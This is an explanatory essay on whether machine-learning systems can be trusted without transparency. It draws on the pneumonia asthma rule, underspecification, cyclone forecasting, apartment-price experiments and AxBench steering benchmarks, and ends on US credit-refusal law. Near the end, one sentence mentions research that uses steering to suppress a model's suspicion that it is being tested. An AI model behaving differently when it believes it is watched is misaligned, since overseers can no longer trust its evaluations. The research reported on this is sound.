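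- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system's design, data and results make sense.

MASAI is unusually strong validation, but it showed that the whole screening arrangement was reliable, whereas Durán and Jongsma usually write about the reliability of the algorithm. A hospital that took the trial as proof that Transpara is reliable might think it could remove the remaining radiologist, which the evidence doesn't support.

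Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency can't achieve what its supporters expect. Suppose a second program produces a heat map of the places on a mammogram that most influenced the first. A radiologist then needs a reason to believe that the heat map is faithful. If that reason comes from a third program, the radiologist needs a reason to believe that one too. This argument counts against the idea that an explanation alone justifies trust. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, since researchers can test a heat map's reliability, for instance by covering the highlighted area and checking whether the score changes.

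The article's summary says that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but a later passage calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Several commentators doubted that reliabilism could replace transparency, and asked in effect how anyone could know that an algorithm was reliable without examining its inner workings. Durán and Jongsma (2021) replied in *Response to our reviewers* that the indicators provide that knowledge without such an examination.

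They added that their list of indicators was open, and they were happy to include one suggested by a commentator, Thomas Grote, which measures how uncertain a system is about each result. They also said that doctors don't have to be programmers, but should know what data goes into the system and how good it is, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the procedure in question.

This reply explains where the evidence can come from, but not how much is enough. Durán and Jongsma did not rank the indicators by importance, so two hospitals could look at the same ones and reach opposite decisions. The MASAI researchers set a threshold for their own trial by fixing the 20 per cent margin in advance. Whether 20 per cent was the right margin is open to argument, but the researchers could not have chosen it to suit the results.

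### When high accuracy is not enough

In a later chapter, published in its final form in 2026, Durán sorts the indicators into three types. The first covers technical performance, such as error rates and the handling of data. The second is whether the system draws on sound scientific concepts and expertise. The third is social and includes replication and debate among scientists. He thinks good technical performance is necessary for reliability but not enough by itself.

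His main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence that the original network had found a real pattern.

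Durán objects that nobody is justified in calling a stranger a criminal because of the distance between their eyes, however well the network sorts photographs. Crime depends on laws, policing and social conditions, and the network's verdicts reflected none of these. He argues that transparency would not have helped, because knowing which facial features produced a verdict doesn't justify it. He concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanations could disagree. An explanation might at least have shown that the network was using nothing relevant to crime.

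The example is less of a problem for testing than it may seem. The labels recorded whether the police wanted someone or a court had convicted them, so even a perfect score would not have measured criminality. Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photographs. A critic could check both points by looking at the labels and trying new photographs, without examining the network's inner workings. The same is true of many misleading test results. One exception was a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, where doctors caught the problem partly because they could read a related model.

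A system can also be reliable in one place but not another, as Durán illustrates with Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. American doctors had reported success with it, although journalists later found that some of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Hospitals there could therefore not rely on the American record, even though the local doctors may have been the ones who were wrong.

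Paul Humphreys, who gave the standard definition of opacity, argues that a few outrageous errors should count against a system's reliability even if they are too rare to affect its statistics. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against him. Researchers can meet part of the objection by counting serious errors separately, as Gommers and colleagues did when they reported large and fast-growing interval cancers. But very rare errors remain hard to rule out. If a particular serious error never occurred in the AI group's 53,043 examinations, researchers could conclude only that it is probably rarer than about one in 17,700 (the rule is to divide three by the number of trials).

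A justified belief doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable system that warns when a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and many of these babies will never develop the infection. Both doctors believe the warning and want to be safe, and they would still have to decide which risk to take even if they could see how the algorithm works.

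## A pneumonia model that scored well and was not used

The Swedish trial compared women's outcomes under two ways of reading mammograms. In the mid-1990s, researchers trying to predict pneumonia deaths had only hospital records, which showed how patients fared under the treatment their doctors had chosen. A neural network predicted those deaths well, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because a more readable model had learned from the records to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

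The project aimed to help doctors decide which patients to admit. About one in ten patients in the records died, so those at high risk belonged in hospital. Patients at low risk could take antibiotics at home, which is much cheaper and, for them, safer.

### The asthma rule

Two decades after working on the project, Rich Caruana described it with Lou and other new colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The paper reports that one of the methods the project tried produced a list of if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

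Patients with asthma in the records died less often than other patients because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. The model had no information that would separate the effect of asthma from the effect of this care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have discharged patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on intensive care.

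Nobody could read such a rule in the neural network, but Caruana and colleagues were certain that it had learned the same pattern. A logistic regression, a simpler model that multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results, had learned it too. In that model, the researchers could just change the weight for asthma from negative to positive.

The researchers could have repaired the network too, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected it because they didn't know what other errors it contained. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, and the network had learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

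### How much accuracy the project gave up

Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the bad outcome than for a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. On one set of records, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

Those two scores come from tests that Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. They trained 11 models on data from 1,601 patients and tested them on another 686. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. The project's other, larger set of records covered only deaths.

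| Model | Readable? | AUC for dire outcomes (686 test patients) | AUC for deaths (4,352 test patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | 0.863 | About 0.86 |
| List of 35 rules | Yes | 0.851 | Not reported |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Additive model from 2015 | Yes | Not tested | 0.857 |

The decision sacrificed less than the comparison of 0.86 with 0.77 suggests. The 35 rules scored close to the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had also done unusually badly. It scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and got worse with all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables.

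The models differed even less on the larger set of records. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) counted the deaths among patients each model had predicted would survive. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers would have needed between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the others.

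### Why the test data could not expose the error

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are cases set aside before training. Cooper and colleagues randomly assigned 9,847 of their 14,199 patients to the training set and the other 4,352 to the test set. The random split made the test fair, but it also ensured that the asthma patients in both sets had received the same intensive care.

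Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. A test set with 300 asthma patients who received intensive care contains about 15 deaths. A model that puts their risk at 5 per cent predicts 15 deaths and looks perfect. A model that puts it at 20 per cent predicts 60 and looks badly wrong, although a doctor needs the 20 per cent figure before sending somebody home. The dangerous model therefore scores better on the test. Adding more records of the same kind would confirm the result, and so would a separate check on the asthma patients.

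Tests on held-out data showed how well the models predicted deaths under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if the care changed. Cooper and colleagues had records only of people treated in hospital, and they pointed out in their 1997 study that it would be unethical to send seriously ill patients home at random to find out. They instead explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma patients are a clear exception to this assumption.

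The 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues included people treated at home but still needed a similar assumption. Doctors had sent home 280 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. The network would have sent home 394, of whom also five had a dire outcome. By these figures, 114 more people could have stayed at home without additional harm, and the researchers estimated that this reduction in admissions would save almost $1.5 billion a year across the United States. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

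### A model that doctors can edit

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that scored about as well as the network. In their additive model, each fact about a patient contributes a number to a risk score, and a graph shows how that number depends on the fact. The score is

S = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

where b is a baseline and each g depends on two facts together. The patient's probability of dying is 1/(1 + e^(−S)).

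A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 per cent. If asthma contributes −0.3, the score falls to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6 per cent. If a doctor redraws the graph so that asthma contributes +0.3, the risk rises to 13 per cent and the rest of the model stays the same. These asthma figures are invented, but the model had learned a negative value for asthma.

The pneumonia model had 46 graphs for single facts and ten for pairs of facts, and they revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with these conditions, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had entered zero for every rate that was normal or missing.

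Editing the model has limits. Doctors know that asthma should raise the risk, but they can't learn from the records by how much. If developers delete the asthma graph and retrain the model, related features such as wheezing may pick up part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations rather than causes, and that they change when someone adds or removes a feature.

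Models also get harder to read as they grow. The same researchers built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, since no expert can study them all carefully. A term that endangers a small group of patients might be far down that list.

### Whether anyone needed to read a model

In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on data from a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on its test set. He argued that it would not be safe to use on patients unless a human expert could first understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports the claim that a high test score is not enough to establish safety. It doesn't show that reading the model is the only remedy, and the mammogram trial is evidence that it isn't, since the radiologists could neither read nor edit Transpara's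 networks.

If Cynthia Rudin is right that simpler models often match deep networks, hospitals could follow Caruana's rule with little loss of accuracy. In a 2019 article, she urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argued that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The pneumonia results fit her argument, and so do the results for hospital readmission, where the additive model scored 0.783 and the best unreadable one 0.784. However, all these models used tables of meaningful facts, the kind of data for which her claim is strongest.

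The philosopher Maya Krishnan takes nearly the opposite view in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified belief or fair treatment, and can often get it another way. In the pneumonia case, the researchers had several alternatives to reading a model.

One option was to choose a better outcome to predict. If intensive care had counted as a bad result, asthma would have looked dangerous. The 2005 study partly did this by counting intensive care admissions for respiratory failure, cardiac arrest or shock. But an asthma patient who was admitted as a precaution and recovered would still have counted as a success.

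An audit of the data would probably have revealed the problem without any model. Someone would have had to make a table of death rates for each condition and show it to a doctor. The table would have shown that patients with asthma died less often, and the doctor could have asked why.

A trial could miss the fault. The 1997 study proposed giving the predictions to some doctors and not to others, then comparing their patients. The 2005 study cites a trial with 1,743 patients in which access to a different prediction model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Suppose 5 per cent of the patients in a trial of that size had asthma. About 44 of them would be in the group whose doctors saw the predictions. If those doctors sent all 44 home, and this raised their risk of death from 5 to 20 per cent, about seven more people would die. With nearly 90 deaths expected in each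 group anyway, the difference could easily be mistaken for chance. More likely, the doctors would ignore the advice because they knew that asthma raises the risk, and the trial would show that the model was safe when used by doctors who could spot this mistake.

All these methods depend on somebody knowing where to look. One black-box test nearly avoids this problem. A tester takes a patient's record, changes "asthma: no" to "asthma: yes", and sees whether the predicted risk goes up or down. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such tests contrastive evaluations. The tester needn't suspect asthma, because a computer can vary each of the 46 facts in turn and list the results for a doctor. The doctor would probably notice the result for asthma, just as the researchers noticed the rule.

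But a network can also learn patterns that appear only in combinations of facts. There are 1,035 possible pairs of 46 facts and 15,180 groups of three, and no doctor would check every one. The additive model consists entirely of its 56 graphs, so a doctor who has read them all knows that no combination of three facts has a special effect. Someone testing a black box can report only that the combinations they tried looked reasonable. The researchers rejected the network because of this limit on testing, which would have remained even if somebody had fixed the asthma problem.

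Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem to the extent that it may prevent people from making sure a model works beyond its original data, or from making good decisions with it. The pneumonia researchers planned to use old records to change who went to hospital, and they had no outcomes from the new arrangement to test the model against. By this standard, a readable model mattered more to them than it would to a clinic with a good trial of the exact system it wants to use.

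### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Every accurate model trained on those records learned the misleading asthma pattern, because the pattern was really in the data. D'Amour and colleagues describe another way a good test score can mislead. Training is underspecified if it could produce many different models with equally good scores on held-out data. These models can behave very differently in use, even though developers may treat them as interchangeable.

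One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Its two unknowns are how many people each infected person infects per day at the start (β) and how many days a person stays infectious on average (D). In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of about β − 1/D per day, so any two versions with the same β − 1/D fit the early data equally well. The table shows this for a city of one million people, starting with ten infections.

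| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| Days infectious (D) | 5 | 20 |
| People infected per day (β) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Early growth rate (β − 1/D) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Infected after three weeks | About 82 | About 82 |
| Infected at the peak | 63,000 | 300,000 |
| Infected at some point | 583,000 | 940,000 |

A developer who trained on some days from the first three weeks and tested on the rest could not tell the two versions apart. But a city that used the wrong one to plan its hospital beds might have only about a fifth of the beds it needed. Which version the developer got could depend on the arbitrary value of D at which the training program started its search.

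Anyone who can read this model can see that one version is based on a 20-day infection, ask doctors how long patients stay infectious, and discard the version that doesn't match their answer. A neural network rarely has a number with such a clear meaning.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices in training, such as the initial weights. On ordinary test images, the copies' average accuracy was about 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, the average fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some copies handled pixelated images better than others, although their accuracy on ordinary images was no reason to prefer them.

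Rudin's argument relies on the same abundance of models. If many models fit the data equally well, developers have a better chance of finding a readable one, but they also have less reason to think the one they happened to get will work under new conditions. Readability lets someone with outside knowledge reject the versions that make no sense, as a doctor could with the 20-day infection, but it doesn't solve this problem by itself.

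Developers who can't read a model can still test it under the new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues call for explicit tests of any behaviour that the ordinary held-out test doesn't guarantee. Developers have to test the trained model that people will rely on, since another model trained the same way may behave differently. They also have to think of which conditions to test, and pixelated images are easier to think of than a hidden effect of intensive care.

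### Storms missing from the training data

Weather forecasters know to worry about the worst storms, because these are rare and a future one may be stronger than any on record. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues published a test of whether a neural network could forecast such a storm. They used FourCastNet, which learns from past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours and builds longer forecasts by repeating this step.

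The researchers trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained another without the periods that had tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest on the usual scale. They then tested both on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The two versions were about equally accurate on the world's weather in general, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms properly and often predicted a storm that reached only about Category 2.

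This failure did not show up in the global average because Category 5 storms make up a tiny part of the weather. Sun and colleagues found it with a black-box test. They knew what was missing from the training data, so they could design a distribution shift to test for it. They also had records of how the real storms developed, whereas the pneumonia researchers had no records of what happened to asthma patients whom doctors had sent home.

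Other versions of the network were trained on strong cyclones from every ocean basin except one, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some success with Category 5 storms in the missing basin, so the network could apply what it had learned in one region to another. A forecasting service could use that result without knowing how the network made the transfer. It would worry less about a basin with few strong storms on record than about a storm stronger than any in the training data.

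The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learned model, AIFS, in daily service since February 2025. The centre says AIFS beats its physics-based model on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. AIFS is also the more opaque of the two, because scientists wrote the physics-based model's equations and can explain them.

AIFS is also much easier to check than a pneumonia model. It produces several forecasts a day, and each can be compared with the actual weather within about two weeks. The forecast doesn't change the weather, but a prediction that sends a patient home changes the patient's risk. A hospital that followed the asthma rule would have seen the harm in its records only after patients had died.

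Daily checks provide much less evidence about the strongest cyclones, because only a handful of Category 5 storms occur in a typical year. The centre still runs its physics-based model alongside AIFS, so forecasters can compare the two when a dangerous storm is developing. If the physics-based model predicts a much stronger storm, they have a reason to distrust AIFS's milder forecast before the storm arrives.

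## Experiments in which seeing inside did not help

The pneumonia researchers found the asthma error because they could read one of their models and knew enough medicine to see that the rule was dangerous. Many users have less expertise and time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether such people use a model better when they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

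### The same predictions, shown in four ways

The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of facts about an apartment. Its simpler version used two facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicted a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. The longer version used six more facts, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. The researchers gave both versions the same numbers for bathrooms and floor space, and chose typical apartments for which the rounded predictions were identical.

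In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups used either the two-fact or the eight-fact model, with its formula either shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The four groups with a model also saw the same predictions, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

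Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the average results for the first ten of the new apartments, which had ordinary layouts.

| | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
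|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight facts, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula guessed the model's predictions much more accurately than the others. Those who saw the long formula did worst, so showing more of a model did not always make it easier to predict.

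Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) shows that they would have done better if they had. The model's errors on these ten apartments average about $180,000, while every group that adjusted the model's predictions was off by at least $232,000. Having a model still helped people a great deal, but seeing its formula did not help them further.

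### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, even in an apartment with only one bedroom. The eleventh was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model predicted $1.19 million, 83 per cent too high. The researchers invented the twelfth, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of about $1.5 million.

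People with a model priced the eleventh apartment less accurately than people without one, and among those with a model, the people who saw its formula did worse than those who did not. They also stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the twelfth apartment. The researchers had expected a visible formula to help people catch such mistakes. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, dividing the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people, and got similar results.

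The third experiment had 1,000 participants and a different order of events. People estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model, a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

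Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the short formula and people who used the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert also made no significant difference. But this time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes on the two odd apartments.

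Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change, one of which was information overload. A formula puts more numbers on the screen, and people who are busy with them may overlook a strange layout. In the third experiment, everyone had already looked at each apartment without that distraction.

The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess at the model's prediction while making their own final estimate. Those who knew the short formula could work out that the model would predict a high price for three bathrooms. The others seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and were anchored on a more sensible price.

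The fourth experiment tested the first explanation by no longer asking its 800 participants to guess the model's prediction. Everyone used the two-fact model, and half saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the average estimates for two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
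|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | About $1.5 million | About $1.1 million |
| Formula shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Formula hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Formula hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's bad predictions, as before. Among people who received the warning, the remaining differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. This fits the overload explanation, although the researchers did not record what participants looked at or ask how they reasoned. They suggested training a second model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them.

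The formula did help the researchers. They could see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed apartments that it would misprice. A black-box test that varied the number of bathrooms would have revealed the same weakness, but reading the formula was easier. The participants also had the whole formula, but they were using it to price apartments rather than to look for faults. These short experiments with laypeople can't rule out that an estate agent with an hour to study the formula would have done better.

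Expertise may not be enough to prevent misuse, however. The paper cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them. One of the tools displayed additive models, the type that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia.

### When an explanation is worth checking

People in the apartment experiments both moved away from good predictions and stayed too close to bad ones. Psychologists call the second error over-reliance. Both errors can make a person with an AI system less accurate than the system alone.

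*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments to compare people working with an AI system against whichever did better alone, the people or the system. The combinations did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a loss of about two points. The combinations tended to do better than either partner alone when the people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

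*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work with AI agents that find new studies, screen them and extract the results, with very little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it estimates the loss at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52. The two intervals overlap, so the larger figure is weak evidence that the problem has grown. That figure also depends on how accurately the agents read the studies.

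These averages don't show whether explanations help, because they compare combinations of people and AI with people or AI alone. They also set a high standard, since a combination has to beat the better of the two. A hospital often doesn't know in advance whether its doctors or its software will be better at a particular task, and a combination that beats the doctors may still be worth having. The mammogram trial compared AI-supported screening with ordinary screening for that reason.

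Some experiments have found that explanations help. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford University reported five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people who got an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who got only the answer. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes a wrong answer easier to catch and catching it is worth the effort. By this account, the apartment formula was a poor aid. Its arithmetic was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the mistake of applying the formula to an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

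A 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how a language model's explanations affected 308 people answering factual questions with its help. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources and contradictions without knowing anything about the model's internals.

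An explanation can also describe the model wrongly. The apartment formula was the model itself, but explanations of neural networks, such as a heat map of a mammogram, are usually simplified approximations made afterwards. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, warn that a heat map may reflect a quirk of the explanation method and give users "an illusion of understanding". They propose checking first that a single method gives consistent explanations for closely related cases, and then that different methods agree with each other. They require the first check because several methods can agree and all be wrong.

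### Steering a language model from the inside

Engineers can change a language model's internals as well as look at them. In steering, they alter the model's activations while it writes, to push its replies in a chosen direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several steering methods with telling the model what to do.

At any point in a language model, the activations form a long list of numbers, h. To steer, engineers choose another list of the same length, w, which they hope represents a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They multiply it by a strength α and add it:

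new h = h + αw

For example, if the activations had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1), w = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the new activations would be (5, 5). The rest of the model then runs on these values. A larger α usually makes the model worse at following the user's instruction.

Finding w is the hard part, because one activation usually plays a part in many concepts, so researchers can't just increase a single number for bridges. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate the concepts. Researchers train it to convert the activations into a much longer list in which almost every number is zero, and then to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each position in the longer list is called a feature and has its own w. Researchers, or more often another language model, label each feature based on the texts that activate it. The method became popular for exploring large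 models because nobody has to choose the concepts in advance.

Wu and colleagues used two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about two and nine billion parameters. For each test, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoders. The task was to make the model follow an ordinary instruction while including the concept in its reply. Another language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the final score zero.

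They also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. They scored detection by AUC, the measure Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the engineer puts it before the user's request. For detection, a language model rates the text. | 0.894 | 0.929 |
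| LoReFT | Training leaves the weights alone and learns a small adjustment to the activations. | 0.741 | |
| Full fine-tuning | Training adjusts all the weights, using example replies that contain the concept. | 0.676 (smaller model only) | |
| LoRA | Training learns a compact set of changes to the weights. | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one w that can both detect the concept and produce it. | 0.543 | 0.938 |
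| Difference in means | w is the average activation on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it. | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | w comes from the feature with the matching label. | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder with selection | w comes from the feature that best separates labelled examples. | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | w is the main direction in the differences between random pairs of activations. | 0.127 | 0.712 |
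| Principal component analysis | w is the direction in which activations on texts with the concept vary most. | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | w comes from a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept. | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | Training finds a w that makes the example replies more likely. | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting, which needs no access to a model's internals, steered the models best. It beat sparse autoencoders on 94.5 per cent of the concepts, with ties counted as half. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for sparse autoencoders hardly changed.

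The next three methods alter the model's internals, but the engineer doesn't need to know what any of the numbers mean, because training keeps whatever changes make the example replies more likely. The poor results therefore came from methods that try to find a concept inside the model and strengthen it, though one of these, ReFT-r1, did fairly well.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering the model towards it. Choosing the sparse autoencoder's features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Knowing which activations accompany a concept is evidently different from knowing which ones cause the model to write about it.

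Wu and colleagues blamed part of the sparse autoencoders' poor performance on their labels, which were written by an automated system that tended to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. *AxBench* appeared in January 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but other researchers soon tried to improve on the *AxBench* results.

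### Narrowing the gap

One approach was to choose better features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to a concept in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect what the model writes. Most features were mainly one or the other. *AxBench* labeled features by what they respond to, so many of the features it used may have been the wrong kind for steering. Selecting output features nearly tripled the sparse autoencoders' score on the larger model, and at one of the two layers tested, the autoencoders beat every other method that steers through activations.

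*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a similar gain from a different way of selecting features, which raised the average score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The higher score is still less than half of what prompting achieved on the same model in *AxBench*.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled each feature with the topic tag it followed most closely, using Stack Exchange posts that users had already tagged with topics such as "baseball". They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, though not to prompting. But the procedure discards all but the 50 best matches, so it is less suited to an engineer who needs a particular concept than to one who can choose among those available.

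*From Input to Output* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a better explanation can help. Its agent interprets each feature by both the text that activates it and the effect of changing it. A language model then used these interpretations to choose which features to steer with. Across different numbers of features kept, this selection scored 23.2 per cent better than no selection and 30.5 per cent better than the output-feature test from 2025. These figures imply that the older test did slightly worse than no selection in this experiment, which used Gemma-2-2B, so its earlier success may not carry over to every model.

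Other researchers got larger gains by training w for the task instead of looking for it among existing features. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports a training method that substantially narrowed the gap to prompting on models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a method that learns to imitate the changes a prompt makes to the activations. It scored higher than both prompting and LoRA on two of the *AxBench* tests, one for each Gemma model, so prompting is no longer the best method on every part of the benchmark. But this method copies the effect of a prompt, which engineers can do without knowing how the prompt works.

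These results don't show that fully understanding a language model would be useless for controlling it. A sparse autoencoder gives only a partial view of the model. It doesn't reconstruct the activations exactly, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that its features are not guaranteed to include everything the model represents. Someone who knew how the whole model produced its replies might be able to steer it far better than these methods allow.

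Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the benchmark also favours prompting because developers had trained the models to follow instructions. An engineer who wants a model to mention baseball can ask it to. *AxBench* did not test attempts to change something the model may not report or control, where asking is less dependable. One example is a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which some researchers have tried to suppress by steering.

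## Credit refusals that must come with reasons

Participants in the apartment experiments wanted good estimates, and seeing the model's formula did not help them. An applicant who is refused credit wants to know why, and American and European law often entitle them to an answer. A lender that cannot give reasons may therefore be legally barred from using a model, even if years of records show that it predicts defaults very well.

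### What an American lender must disclose

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main American law against discrimination in lending, to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

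The details are in Regulation B, written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. The lender must state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and can't just cite its internal policy or tell applicants that their score was too low. Under the CFPB's official comments, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. There is no fixed number, but the agency thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

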